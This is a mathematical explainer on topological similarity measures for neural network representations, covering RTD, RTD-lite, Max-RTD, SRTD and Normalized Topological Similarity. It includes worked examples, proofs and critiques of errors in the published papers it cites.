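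The dimension of H1(Ĝ) follows from this. The second arrow carries the loops of the union into H1(Ĝ), and by exactness it sends to zero those that come from w. What survives is the set of loops in the union that w doesn't account for, which algebraists call the *cokernel* of the first arrow. The third arrow leads from H1(Ĝ) into H0(w), and by exactness it reaches exactly those combinations of clusters that the last arrow sends to zero. These make up the *kernel* of the last arrow. If clusters A and B of w lie in the same cluster of the union, the difference A − B belongs to this kernel. Its dimension is k_w(t) − k_u(t), because every cluster of the union contains at least one cluster of w. Therefore

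dim H1(Ĝ) = (clusters that only the union has merged) + (loops that only the union has),

which is the quantity inside the integral.

A single bar can be partly a cluster bar and partly a loop bar. Suppose the first network places a, b, c and d at consecutive corners of a regular hexagon with side 1. Neighboring inputs are then 1 apart, a and c are 1.73 apart, as are b and d, and a and d are 2 apart. The second network places a and d only 0.5 apart and all other pairs more than 2 apart. A bar starts at threshold 0.5, when the union joins a and d but w still has them in separate clusters. At threshold 1, w connects a to d through b and c, so the clusters match again. But the union now has a ring through all four inputs, while w has only an open chain, so the same bar continues as a loop bar until threshold 1.73, when triangles fill in the ring. Its total length is 1.23, with 0.5 from the clusters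 and 0.73 from the loop.

The cluster part of RTD, the integral of k_w(t) − k_u(t), equals the total length of the minimum spanning tree of w minus that of min(w, w′), because the finite H0 bars of a graph have the same lengths as the edges of its minimum spanning tree. *RTD-Lite* (Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues, 2025) bases a faster measure on this difference. The loop part has no such formula, so computing it requires the full auxiliary complex.

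### The doubled matrix

Software for persistent homology accepts a matrix of distances and returns a barcode. To use it for RTD, we need a matrix whose degree-1 barcode is the cross-barcode. Barannikov and colleagues first proposed a matrix with 2n rows, made of four blocks:

m = [ 0, w ; w, min(w, w′) ],

where the semicolon separates the upper two blocks from the lower two.

Each input now appears as two points, an ordinary copy a and a starred copy a\*. The starred copies are all at distance 0 from one another. The distance between two ordinary copies a and b is min(w_ab, w′_ab). The distance from a to b\* is w_ab, and the distance from a to a\* is 0. The Vietoris-Rips rule can use these values even though they are not distances in any real space.

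At threshold 0, the starred copies form one solid block and every ordinary copy is attached to it, so the complex is connected from the start and has no finite H0 bars. If the second network places a and b closer together than the first does, the edge from a to b appears when t reaches w′_ab and completes a ring through a, b, b\* and a\*. When t reaches w_ab, the edges from a to b\* and from b to a\* appear, and triangles fill in the ring. If w connects a and b earlier through a chain of other inputs, the ring becomes equivalent to a loop in the union, as in the hexagon example. If the first network places a and b at least as close together as the second does, the edges all appear at the same threshold and create no bar.

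Ballester and colleagues describe a later form of the construction that adds an extra point, O. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) uses two closely related matrices of this form, with O at distance 0 from one copy of every input and infinitely far from the other. Adding O makes the exact sequence hold in every degree. In degree 1, the degree RTD uses, the barcode is the same with or without O.

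### Worked examples with four inputs

In the first example, two networks each have a layer with a single neuron. The inputs a, b, c and d have activations 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the first network and 0, 1, 5 and 6 in the second. The first network spaces the inputs evenly, and the second separates them into two pairs.

No two inputs are further apart in the first network than in the second, so min(w, w′) = w. The union is therefore identical to the first network, and RTD(w, w′) = 0. In the other direction, the union connects all four inputs at threshold 1, but the second network keeps the two pairs separate until threshold 4. This gives one cluster bar from 1 to 4. Neither network has any loops, so RTD(w′, w) = 3. The spanning trees give the same values. Their lengths are 3 for the first network, 6 for the second and 3 for the union, and subtracting the union's length from each network's length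 gives 0 and 3.

Linear CKA stays close to 1 despite the split. The mean-centered activations are (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (−3, −2, 2, 3). Their dot product is 11 and their squared lengths are 5 and 26, so CKA is 11²/(5 · 26) ≈ 0.93.

The second example is the relabelled pair, whose barcodes are identical when computed separately. The activations are 0, 1, 5 and 6 in one network and 0, 5, 1 and 6 in the other, which gives the following distances.

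| Pair of inputs | w | w′ | min(w, w′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| a, c | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| a, d | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| b, c | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| b, d | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| c, d | 1 | 5 | 1 |

At threshold 1, each network joins its inputs into two pairs. The union has both networks' edges, which form a ring from a to b to d to c and back to a. The first network has two clusters where the union has one, and they stay separate until the edge from b to c appears at threshold 4. This gives a cluster bar from 1 to 4. The ring is a loop that the first network lacks, and it lasts until the same edge divides it into two triangles at threshold 4. This gives a loop bar from 1 to 4. Adding the lengths of the two bars gives RTD(w, w′) = 3 + 3 = 6, and by symmetry RTD(w′, w) is also 6. The difference between the tree lengths, which are 6 for the first network and 3 for the union, accounts for only half of this.

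The same method applies to two earlier examples. When cats and trucks regroup at the corners of a 1-by-2 rectangle, RTD is 2 in each direction, with a cluster bar and a loop bar, each from 1 to 2. The loop bar ends at 2 because the first network forms the same ring at that threshold, and the ring stays open in the union until 2.24. For the unit square and a copy stretched to twice its width, RTD is 0 in one direction and 1.41 in the other.

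| Pair of representations | RTD(w, w′) | RTD(w′, w) | RTD after scaling, averaged | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 5, 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Square and stretched square | 0 | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Cats and trucks regrouped | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 and 0, 5, 1, 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.09 | 0.15 |

After RTD's standard scaling, the two measures rank these four pairs in the same order of similarity. But 1 − CKA grows about twelvefold from the first row to the last, while the scaled RTD roughly triples.

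### From one cross-barcode to a score

Because bars grow with the activations, a network whose activations were ten times larger than the other's would produce long bars through the difference in scale alone. Real layers also contain too many inputs for a single barcode. Barannikov and colleagues deal with both problems in the full procedure:

1. Draw 500 inputs at random and compute w and w′ for them.
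2. Divide each matrix by its own 0.9 quantile, the distance that 90 per cent of its pairs do not exceed.
3. Build the doubled matrix, compute its degree-1 barcode and add up the lengths of the bars.
4. Swap w and w′, repeat step 3, and take the average of the two sums.
5. Repeat everything for ten random draws and average the results.

Scaling makes RTD independent of the overall size of the activations. A high quantile is safer for this than the largest distance, which a single outlier can determine. But scaling also affects which network appears to lack something. In the first example, the quantiles are 2.5 and 5.5 (interpolating between neighbouring values). After division, neighbouring inputs are 0.4 apart in the evenly spaced network. In the other network, inputs within a pair are 0.18 apart and the pairs are 0.73 apart. The evenly spaced network, which lacked nothing on raw distances,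 now merges each pair later than the other network does. This produces two bars with a total length of 0.44. The other direction has one bar of length 0.33, so the average is 0.38. Each direction's result therefore depends on the scaling rule, which matters when interpreting the two separately. Wang and Hu call the rule heuristic and argue that it can't remove all effects of scale between different settings.

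Averaging makes the score symmetric, but it also conceals how different the directions can be. An extreme case is a second network that maps all inputs to the same point. On raw distances, Barannikov and colleagues show, the cross-barcode then reproduces the ordinary barcode of the first network, one degree higher. RTD(w, w′) is therefore the length of the first network's spanning tree, while RTD(w′, w) is 0 because the collapsed network has already merged everything. (Scaling is impossible here, since the 0.9 quantile of the collapsed network is 0.)

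The same case shows that RTD has no fixed maximum. If the first network places all inputs exactly 1 apart, the tree has length 499 for 500 inputs but 99 for 100 inputs. We can therefore compare two RTD scores only if they come from subsamples of the same size. Barannikov and colleagues chose to add up the bars, which the exact sequence does not require, based on experiments and the sum's relation to the earth mover's distance. That distance measures how much mass must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. They consider the cross-barcode itself more precise, since it also shows at which distances the networks disagree.

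Subsampling the inputs keeps the computation manageable. Computing the distances takes time proportional to the square of the number of inputs times the total width of the two layers, but the later steps don't depend on width. With 500 inputs, the doubled matrix describes 1,000 points, which form about 500,000 edges and 166 million triangles. Computing a degree-1 barcode takes time at most proportional to the cube of the total number of points, edges and triangles. The number of triangles grows as the cube of the number of inputs, so the worst-case time grows as the ninth power of the number of inputs. Tulchinskii and colleagues describe at least exponential growth, which is true if we count groups of points of every size, but a degree-1 barcode only needs groups of up to three.

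In practice the calculation is much faster than this, because the algorithm's matrices are mostly zeros and the software runs on GPUs. Memory is still a limit, though. Tulchinskii and colleagues ran out of GPU memory when they tried to compute RTD for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at once. The doubled matrix alone would have ten billion entries.

Barannikov and colleagues found that ten draws are usually enough for a stable average. But even with a stable average, RTD can hardly detect whether two networks represent a small cluster similarly. A draw of 500 from 50,000 images contains on average only half an image from a cluster of 50, and repeating the draw ten times doesn't help, because each barcode is computed from a single draw.

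### What a score of zero guarantees

Barannikov and colleagues prove that if RTD is zero in both directions and in every degree, the two networks have the same barcodes, and their clusters, loops and voids are also in the same places. "Every degree" includes higher-degree versions of RTD, which use the degree-2 barcode of Ĝ, the degree-3 barcode, and so on.

The proof follows from the exact sequence, which continues to the left through H2, H3 and higher degrees. If every homology group of Ĝ is zero, each map from the homology of w to that of the union matches the two groups exactly (it is an isomorphism). The same is true for w′. Each cluster of w therefore contains the same inputs as a cluster of the union, and so the same inputs as a cluster of w′. The relabelled pair shows why the second part of the guarantee matters, because its barcodes are the same but RTD is 6 in each direction.

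An RTD of zero doesn't mean that the distances in the two networks are equal. Suppose that in one network inputs a and b are 1 apart, b and c are 2 apart, and a and c are 3 apart, while in the other network the only difference is that a and c are 2.5 apart. Both networks connect a and b at threshold 1 and add c at threshold 2. The remaining edge connects nothing new, and it fills in the triangle as soon as it appears, so it never creates a loop. On raw distances RTD is therefore zero in both directions and all degrees, although the inputs lie on a straight line in the first network and at the corners of a triangle in the second. Linear CKA does detect the difference, with a value of about 0.98 instead of 1. The standard scaling would also make RTD slightly positive here, because the 0.9 quantiles of the distances differ, which shifts the thresholds at which clusters merge.

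The usual RTD score uses only degree 1. A score of zero implies that both networks have the same clusters at every threshold, but not that they have the same loops, because loops that are present in w but already filled in the union belong to degree 2.

On raw distances, degree-1 RTD can miss a loop that exists in only one of two shapes. One example is the unit square and a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles with side 1, with the corners of each labeled a, b, c and d in order. All sides have length 1, but a and c are 1.41 apart in the square and only 1 apart in the rhombus. The square has a loop from threshold 1 to 1.41. The rhombus never has a loop, because its short diagonal divides it into two triangles that are filled at threshold 1. The union includes the short diagonal, so it has no loop either, and degree-1 RTD is zero in both directions. Degree-2 RTD is 0.41 in one direction,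 but only with the form of the matrix that includes the extra point O. The smaller matrix gives 0 for this pair even in degree 2.

Another limit is that barcode software counts holes over a field (a number system with division, often just 0 and 1), which hides *torsion*, as Walch (2025) points out in *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks*. A shape has torsion if, for instance, it contains a loop that nothing fills in, but something fills in the same loop when it is traversed twice. Only homology with whole-number coefficients shows this, so two networks could meet the zero condition over a field and still differ in torsion. The practical loss is probably small, because torsion is fragile. In one of Walch's tests on a synthetic cloud of 600 points, adding noise to 10 of them removed it completely.

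### RTD is not a metric

RTD doesn't always satisfy the triangle inequality, so it isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. The inequality requires the distance from X to Z to be at most the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z.

Four inputs are enough to show that averaged RTD can violate the triangle inequality. The example compares the square, the rhombus and a network Z that places all four inputs at the same distance from one another. After the standard scaling, the averaged RTD is 0.05 between the square and the rhombus and 0.40 between the rhombus and Z, but 0.59 between the square and Z, which is more than the sum of the other two. Most of the excess comes from the square's loop. Neither the rhombus nor Z has a loop, so the comparison between them includes no bar for one. In the comparison between the square and the rhombus, the short diagonal fills in the loop in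 the union almost immediately. Only the direct comparison of the square with Z includes the loop's bar at full length.

This makes no difference for ranking pairs of networks. It matters when researchers infer one distance from others, for example by concluding that two checkpoints must be similar because each is close to a third. It also affects multidimensional scaling, which places items on a flat map so that the distances between them match a given set of scores as closely as possible. Distances on a map always satisfy the triangle inequality, so they can't reproduce scores that violate it. Barannikov and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to map 90 language models from NAS-Bench-NLP, a collection of 14,322 recurrent architectures, by how similarly they represent 10,000 words.

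## How can the divergence be made faster and symmetric?

RTD is slow because every score requires a full degree-1 barcode, and its value usually depends on which network comes first. Tulchinskii and colleagues make it faster by ignoring loops, which reduces the calculation to a few minimum spanning trees. Wang and Hu make it symmetric by comparing the union of the two neighbour graphs with their intersection, instead of comparing each network's graph with the union.

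### Counting only the clusters

RTD counts clusters that only the union has merged and loops that only the union contains. *RTD-lite* counts just the clusters. If T(w) is the total length of the minimum spanning tree of w, then

RTD-lite(w, w′) = T(w) − T(min(w, w′)).

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide w and w′ each by its own 0.9 quantile, as for RTD.
2. Form the matrix min(w, w′).
3. Find the minimum spanning trees of w and of min(w, w′). Tulchinskii and colleagues use Prim's algorithm, which starts from one input and keeps adding the nearest input that is not yet in the tree.
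4. Subtract the length of the second tree from the length of the first.

Computing the opposite direction takes only one more tree, that of w′, because both directions use the same minimum. For the relabelled inputs at positions 0, 1, 5, 6 and 0, 5, 1, 6, RTD-lite on raw distances is 6 − 3 = 3 in each direction. This is half of RTD's value because RTD-lite leaves out the ring.

A slightly longer procedure also returns the bars. It goes through the edges of the union's tree from shortest to longest, and each edge starts a bar at its length. To find where the bar ends, we take only the earlier union edges and add the edges of w's tree, shortest first, until the two inputs that the current edge joins are connected. The bar ends at the length of the last edge added.

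In the relabelled pair, the union's tree can consist of the edges ab, ac and bd, each of length 1. The tree of w consists of ab and cd, each of length 1, and bc, of length 4.

- For ab, w connects the two inputs at 1. The bar runs from 1 to 1 and has no length.
- For ac, we already have ab. Adding cd at 1 does not connect a to c, but adding bc at 4 does, so the bar runs from 1 to 4.
- For bd, we already have ab and ac. Adding cd at 1 connects b to d through a and c, and this bar has no length either.

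Keeping the earlier union edges prevents double counting. In w, b and d also connect only at 4, but this is the same merge that produced the bar for ac. Tulchinskii and colleagues prove that each edge of w's tree ends exactly one bar. The ends of the bars therefore add up to T(w) and the starts to T(min(w, w′)), so the total length of the bars is T(w) − T(min(w, w′)).

### What RTD-lite saves and what it loses

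Building the trees takes time proportional to n², where n is the number of inputs. Recovering the bars adds a factor that stays below 5 for any realistic n. Computing the distances takes time proportional to n² times the combined width of the two layers, and is usually most of the work. Doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the time and memory.

When Tulchinskii and colleagues compared convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, RTD-lite was about six times faster than RTD. On all 50,000 training images, RTD ran out of memory, RTD-lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36 minutes. The advantage over CKA depends on how one computes CKA, though. Tulchinskii and colleagues give CKA a cubic running time because they count the multiplication of n × n similarity matrices. Linear CKA can instead be computed from YᵀX, which has one entry per pair of neurons, and this is much faster when the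 layers have far fewer neurons than there are inputs.

RTD-lite is also fast enough to make many small comparisons. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared the language model LLaMA2-7B with a version tuned for chat, treating the tokens of each text as the points. They made 64,000 layer comparisons, which took about 0.07 seconds each for texts of around 320 tokens. They then compared 2,048,000 pairs of attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. RTD-lite can compare attention maps, even though they are not point clouds, because it works on any two weighted graphs with the same vertices.

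RTD-lite can't detect differences in loops. Suppose one network places ten inputs along a straight line and another places them in the same order around a ring, with neighboring inputs one unit apart in both. All ten inputs become connected at threshold 1 in both networks and in the union, so RTD-lite is 0 in both directions. RTD on raw distances is 2.08 in one direction, because the union has a loop from threshold 1 to 3.08 that the line lacks.

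If RTD-lite is zero in both directions, the two networks have the same clusters at every threshold, which is also the main thing that a zero from degree-1 RTD guarantees. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the two scores usually moved together. They compared the layers of four kinds of graph neural network during training with the same layers at the end, and RTD and RTD-lite differed clearly only for GraphSAGE. They suggest that loops account for the difference.

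Klabunde and colleagues describe RTD as a measure based on the number of connected components, but that description fits RTD-lite better than the full measure.

### Comparing with the intersection

Ilya Trofimov, who co-authored RTD, mentioned a variant called Max-RTD, and Wang and Hu work out its properties. Max-RTD uses the *intersection* of the two neighbour graphs, which joins two inputs at threshold t only if both networks place them within t of each other. We build this intersection from max(w, w′), the matrix of the larger of the two distances for each pair.

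At every threshold, each network contains the intersection, and the union contains each network. A network may have merged clusters that are still separate in the intersection, and it may have loops that the intersection lacks. Max-RTD(w, w′) adds up both kinds of discrepancy over all thresholds. It measures what w adds to the intersection, while RTD(w, w′) measures what the union adds to w. For clusters alone,

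Max-RTD-lite(w, w′) = T(max(w, w′)) − T(w).

In the relabelled pair, the intersection joins b and c at threshold 4 and the other two inputs at threshold 5. Its tree has length 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, so Max-RTD-lite is 14 − 6 = 8 in each direction.

Wang and Hu's own measure, Symmetric Representation Topology Divergence (SRTD), compares the intersection directly with the union. Let k_i(t) be the number of clusters in the intersection at threshold t, k_u(t) the number in the union, and m(t) the number of independent loops in the union that don't correspond to any loop in the intersection. In degree 1,

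SRTD(w, w′) = ∫ [ k_i(t) − k_u(t) + m(t) ] dt,

and the version for clusters alone is

SRTD-lite(w, w′) = T(max(w, w′)) − T(min(w, w′)).

Swapping the two networks changes neither the maximum nor the minimum, so both scores are symmetric without averaging. *SRTD*, an earlier abstract on the same method, gives this symmetry as the main motivation, arguing that the two directions of RTD often differ widely and that averaging them has no clear justification. SRTD also needs only one doubled matrix and one barcode, whereas RTD needs two of each.

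The bars of SRTD-lite show which inputs are responsible for a difference. Wang and Hu used 1,000 questions with answers to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs from its R1 model. The longest bar had a length of 0.60, out of a total divergence of 80. It corresponded to two questions about whom a person may not marry, one for Canada and one for the UK, which both had the answer "Parents or grandparents".

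The directed cross-barcodes show which network joined two inputs first, because RTD(w, w′) contains only merges that happen later in w than in the union. With SRTD, we have to go back to the two distance matrices for this, because a symmetric bar doesn't show the order.

### How the three divergences fit together

For clusters, the three measures satisfy an exact identity. Going from the intersection to the union in two steps, with w in between, changes the tree length by the same amount as going there directly:

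T(max(w, w′)) − T(min(w, w′)) = [ T(max(w, w′)) − T(w) ] + [ T(w) − T(min(w, w′)) ].

The left side is SRTD-lite, and the bracketed terms on the right are Max-RTD-lite and RTD-lite. For the relabelled pair, the identity gives 11 = 8 + 3. The identity also holds with w′ in the middle, so it holds for the averages over both directions.

With loops included, the two steps can add up to more than the direct comparison. Wang and Hu prove a theorem for every degree, which in degree 1 becomes

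Max-RTD(w, w′) + RTD(w, w′) − SRTD(w, w′) = ∫ g(t) dt,

where g(t) is the number of independent loops that w adds to the intersection and that the union has already filled in. The proof uses another exact sequence. Write H1(B, A) for the vector space of degree-1 discrepancies between a complex A and a larger complex B. Then

H1(w, intersection) → H1(union, intersection) → H1(union, w) → 0.

The dimensions of these spaces, from left to right, are the counts that Max-RTD, SRTD and RTD add up over all thresholds. Because the sequence is exact, every discrepancy on the right comes from one in the middle, and the discrepancies in the middle that map to zero on the right are exactly those that come from the left. The middle dimension therefore equals the sum of the left and right dimensions minus g(t), the dimension of the subspace that the first arrow sends to zero.

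Clusters never contribute to g(t). They can only merge as we add edges to the intersection to reach w and then add more to reach the union, so the changes in the two steps add up exactly to the total change. A loop, however, can appear in the first step and fill in during the second, so comparing only the start and the end misses it.

For example, suppose the first network places a, b, c and d at the corners of a unit square, in order. The second places a, b and c at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, and d on the line from c through a, 1 beyond a. Between thresholds 1 and 1.41, the first network has a ring. The intersection has no ring because the side cd is missing, since c and d are 2 apart in the second network. The union has no open ring either, because it includes the diagonal ac, which has length 1 in the second network. On raw distances, Max-RTD(w, w′) is 0.41, while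 RTD(w, w′) and SRTD are both 0.

SRTD is zero in every degree for this pair, because the intersection and the union both consist of four separate points below threshold 1 and a single piece without holes from threshold 1 on. But the first network has a loop in its barcode and the second has none. So the barcodes can differ even when SRTD is zero in every degree, although they must agree when RTD is zero in both directions and every degree. Wang and Hu describe SRTD as capturing the total topological discrepancy in one barcode, but this example shows that it can miss some of it.

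They also write that the sum of Max-RTD and RTD is strictly greater than SRTD, but the theorem allows equality. The two are equal for the relabelled pair, where Max-RTD is 8, RTD is 6 and SRTD is 14.

### The order of the three scores

For the averaged lite versions, Wang and Hu state as a corollary that

Max-RTD-lite ≥ SRTD-lite ≥ RTD-lite.

The printed order contradicts the paper's own identity, which makes SRTD-lite the sum of RTD-lite and Max-RTD-lite. Neither term is negative, so SRTD-lite can't be smaller than Max-RTD-lite, and the printed order can hold only when RTD-lite is zero. For the relabelled pair, it would require 8 ≥ 11.

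The proof of the corollary establishes a different inequality:

T(max(w, w′)) + T(min(w, w′)) ≥ T(w) + T(w′).

Suppose we fix a threshold and add the edges found only in w′ to the intersection. Each edge that connects two separate clusters reduces the number of clusters by one. Adding the same edges to the graph of w reduces the number by at most as much, because that graph contains the intersection and may already connect some of those clusters. Summing over all thresholds gives the inequality.

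Rearranged, the inequality says that the average Max-RTD-lite is at least as large as the average RTD-lite. Together with the identity, this gives the correct order:

SRTD-lite ≥ Max-RTD-lite ≥ ½ SRTD-lite ≥ RTD-lite.

For the relabelled pair, the four values are 11, 8, 5.5 and 3. The printed corollary is therefore true if we replace SRTD-lite with half its value. A missing factor of one half would also explain why Wang and Hu describe the SRTD-lite curve in their plots as perfectly centred between the other two, since half of SRTD-lite is exactly the mean of those two.

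They also observe, without proof, the same order for the full versions, but in their own results it again holds only if SRTD is halved. In their test with two clusters, the two directions of RTD differ by 13.1, so the average RTD is at least 6.5. The sum of averaged RTD and averaged Max-RTD exceeds SRTD by only about 0.4, so averaged Max-RTD must be at least 6 below SRTD, although the reported order places it above. Anyone comparing an SRTD score with an averaged RTD score should halve the SRTD score first.

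### Where the asymmetry comes from

The formulas for the trees also explain why the two directions of RTD-lite differ. Both subtract the same quantity, T(min(w, w′)), which cancels when we take the difference:

RTD-lite(w, w′) − RTD-lite(w′, w) = T(w) − T(w′).

The asymmetry is the difference in length between the two networks' spanning trees. It contains no information about which inputs the networks connect differently. It also depends on how we scale the two distance matrices, because multiplying all distances by a constant multiplies the tree length by the same constant.

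The evenly spaced inputs at 0, 1, 2, 3 and the two pairs at 0, 1, 5, 6 show how much scaling matters. On raw distances, RTD-lite is 0 in one direction and 3 in the other. Dividing each matrix by its largest distance changes the positions to 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 0, 1/6, 5/6, 1, so both trees have length 1. The minimum joins the inputs within each pair at 1/6 and the two pairs at 1/3, for a total of 2/3. In the maximum, the corresponding lengths are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, for a total of 4/3. RTD-lite is therefore 1/3 in each direction, and SRTD-lite is 2/3. Rescaling has removed the asymmetry, even though only the second network has two separate pairs.

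| Pair of representations | T(w) and T(w′) | RTD-lite, each direction | Max-RTD-lite, each direction | SRTD-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 5, 6, raw | 3 and 6 | 0 and 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| The same, divided by the largest distance | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Square and stretched square, raw | 3 and 4 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Cats and trucks regrouped, raw | 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 3 |
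| 0, 1, 5, 6 and 0, 5, 1, 6, raw | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 8 and 8 | 11 |

The standard division by the 0.9 quantile lies between these two extremes. It gives tree lengths of 1.20 and 1.09 for the first pair, which accounts for the remaining difference of 0.11 between the two directions. If we instead divided every matrix by the length of its own tree, the two directions of RTD-lite would always agree.

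Wang and Hu measured the asymmetry of the full versions of RTD and Max-RTD on synthetic data. They compared a single cloud of 300 points in the plane with versions of it split into 2 to 12 clusters around a circle. RTD was 13.1 higher in one direction than in the other with two clusters, and 7.7 higher with twelve. Max-RTD was higher in the opposite direction by nearly the same amounts, 12.4 and 7.3. They found the same pattern when they compared two-dimensional maps of handwritten digits.

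The theorem explains the near-cancellation. In each direction, RTD and Max-RTD sum to SRTD plus a gap. If the gaps are small, then when RTD is larger in one direction, Max-RTD must be smaller in that direction by about the same amount. The gaps were small. Wang and Hu report half of each gap, which was between 0.23 and 0.49 (0.8 to 3.3 per cent) in one direction and at most 0.06 (0.3 per cent) in the other.

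They conclude that RTD's asymmetry comes from the features behind these gaps, which are loops that appear in one network but in neither the intersection nor the union. The numbers don't support this. With two clusters, the gaps in the two directions differ by 0.7, while the RTD values differ by 13.1. The gaps explain the asymmetry of the *sum* of RTD and Max-RTD, but most of RTD's own asymmetry must have another source. The lite versions are still asymmetric even though they have no gaps.

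Tree length is the more likely source. After a cloud splits into distant clusters, its 0.9 quantile is roughly a distance across the circle. Dividing by it puts the points within each cluster very close together, which makes the tree short, while the single cloud keeps a longer tree. The same scaling probably contributes to the odd fall in RTD-lite on these data as the number of clusters rises. A large difference between the two directions is therefore weak evidence that one network has structure the other lacks. It may only mean that one cloud is more tightly packed at short range once both are scaled to the same overall size.

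### Running times

All these divergences can also be used in a training loss, because the ends of the bars are distances between inputs, which have gradients. Wang and Hu used them to train autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. They trained for 250 epochs in batches of 256.

| Divergence in the loss | What each comparison needs | Total training time |
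|---|---|---|
| RTD | two barcodes | 7,209 s |
| SRTD | one barcode | 3,494 s |
| RTD-lite | three spanning trees | 1,498 s |
| SRTD-lite | two spanning trees | 1,183 s |

SRTD took slightly less than half as long as RTD, as we would expect since it computes one barcode instead of two. SRTD-lite took 21 per cent less time than RTD-lite. These times include training the autoencoder itself, which takes equally long in all four cases, so the divergences alone differ by larger factors than the totals. In a separate benchmark on 5,000 to 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, SRTD-lite was again faster than RTD-lite.

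Halving the number of barcodes doesn't change how quickly the time needed to compute each one grows with the number of inputs. For an experiment with ten small convolutional networks, Wang and Hu estimated that RTD would take several days even with 1,000 inputs. The experiment has 2,880 comparisons (45 pairs of networks with 64 pairs of layers each), so each would take roughly a minute or two. They used 500 inputs for RTD and 5,000 for the lite versions. The larger sample also makes small clusters easier to detect, since it contains on average ten times as many images from each.

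## How can topology be turned into a normalised similarity score?

Because RTD has no upper limit and usually grows with the number of inputs, we can't compare its values across studies that use different sample sizes. Dividing by the tree length T(w) would give the cluster-only versions a score between 0 and 1, since RTD-lite(w, w′) can't exceed T(w). But a few very long bars could still account for most of the score. Wang and Hu found that, in language models, a single bar dominated the total for 1,000 examples from StereoSet, a dataset for measuring stereotypes. They therefore proposed Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), which uses only ranks.

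### Ranking the merges

NTS compares the order in which two networks join the same inputs into clusters. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the distance matrices w and w′, without scaling them.
2. Find the minimum spanning tree of each matrix.
3. Pool the edges of both trees. With n inputs, this gives between n − 1 and 2(n − 1) *core pairs*.
4. Give every core pair one value for each network, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of values.

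The two versions of NTS use different values in step 4. NTS-E uses the distance between the two inputs. NTS-M uses their merge threshold, the lowest threshold at which they belong to the same cluster. This threshold equals the length of the longest edge on the path between them in the network's spanning tree, because the path is complete only when the threshold reaches that length.

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank in its own list and then correlates the ranks. For m pairs without ties, it equals

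ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. It is 1 if both networks put the pairs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Tied values share their average rank.

RSA also compares ranks, but it uses every pair of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, RSA ranks 499,500 distances. NTS ranks at most 1,998 values, because it uses only the pairs at which clusters merge in at least one of the networks.

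To see how the two versions differ, suppose three inputs a, b and c have activations 0, 1 and 3 in one network and 0, 1 and −2 in another.

| Pair of inputs | Distance, first network | Distance, second network | Merge threshold, first network | Merge threshold, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| a, c | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first network's tree consists of ab and bc, and the second's of ab and ac, so all three pairs are core pairs. The distances have ranks 1, 2, 3 in the first network and 1, 3, 2 in the second, so NTS-E is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Both networks join a and b first and then add c, with identical merge thresholds, so NTS-M is 1. NTS-E is lower because c is closer to b in the first network and closer to a in the second. Linear CKA is about 0.62.

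(Wang and Hu print an example with four inputs to make the same point, but its merge orders don't match. Recomputing it gives an NTS-M of about −0.06 instead of 1.)

### What a score of 1 means

Wang and Hu prove that NTS-M is 1 exactly when the merge thresholds of the core pairs have the same order in both networks, including ties. Because the core pairs include both spanning trees, the two networks then form the same clusters in the same order. NTS-M is undefined if one network merges all the inputs at a single threshold, as with evenly spaced inputs at 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the ranks then don't vary.

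An NTS-E of 1 implies an NTS-M of 1. If the distances of the core pairs have the same order in both networks, Kruskal's algorithm processes the pairs in the same order and builds the same tree, with merges in the same order. The three inputs above show that the reverse does not hold.

A perfect NTS means that clusters merge in the same order, but not necessarily at similar distances. If one network places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, both versions of the score are 1, although the third input is an extreme outlier only in the second network. In Wang and Hu's illustration, two point clouds have visibly different layouts and a CKA of about 0.68, but their clusters merge in the same order, so NTS is 1. Researchers can use NTS to check whether two networks group inputs in the same hierarchy, but it can't show that training has pulled two classes further apart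 if the merge order stays the same.

Like RTD-lite, NTS does not measure loops. If one network places ten inputs along a line with slightly increasing gaps, and a second network bends the line into a ring whose closing gap is the largest, both versions of NTS are 1.

### Why unrelated networks score below zero

In NTS, unrelated networks produce a negative correlation, rather than the correlation of 0 that normally indicates no relation. This happens because each core pair is in the list for being short in at least one network. If the networks are unrelated, an edge from either network's tree is short in that network and usually much longer in the other.

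We can estimate the effect for NTS-E by assuming that the two trees share no edges, that each network's own tree edges are shorter than all the edges from the other tree, and that the order is otherwise random. With many inputs, the correlation is then about −0.75. Real distances overlap more, especially in high-dimensional spaces, so the baseline for real networks could be closer to 0.

The relabelled inputs, at 0, 1, 5, 6 in one network and 0, 5, 1, 6 in the other, are an extreme case. Their core pairs ab, cd, bc, ac and bd have distances 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5 in the first network and 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 in the second. NTS-E is −1 and NTS-M is −0.67, while RSA with rank correlation gives only −0.09.

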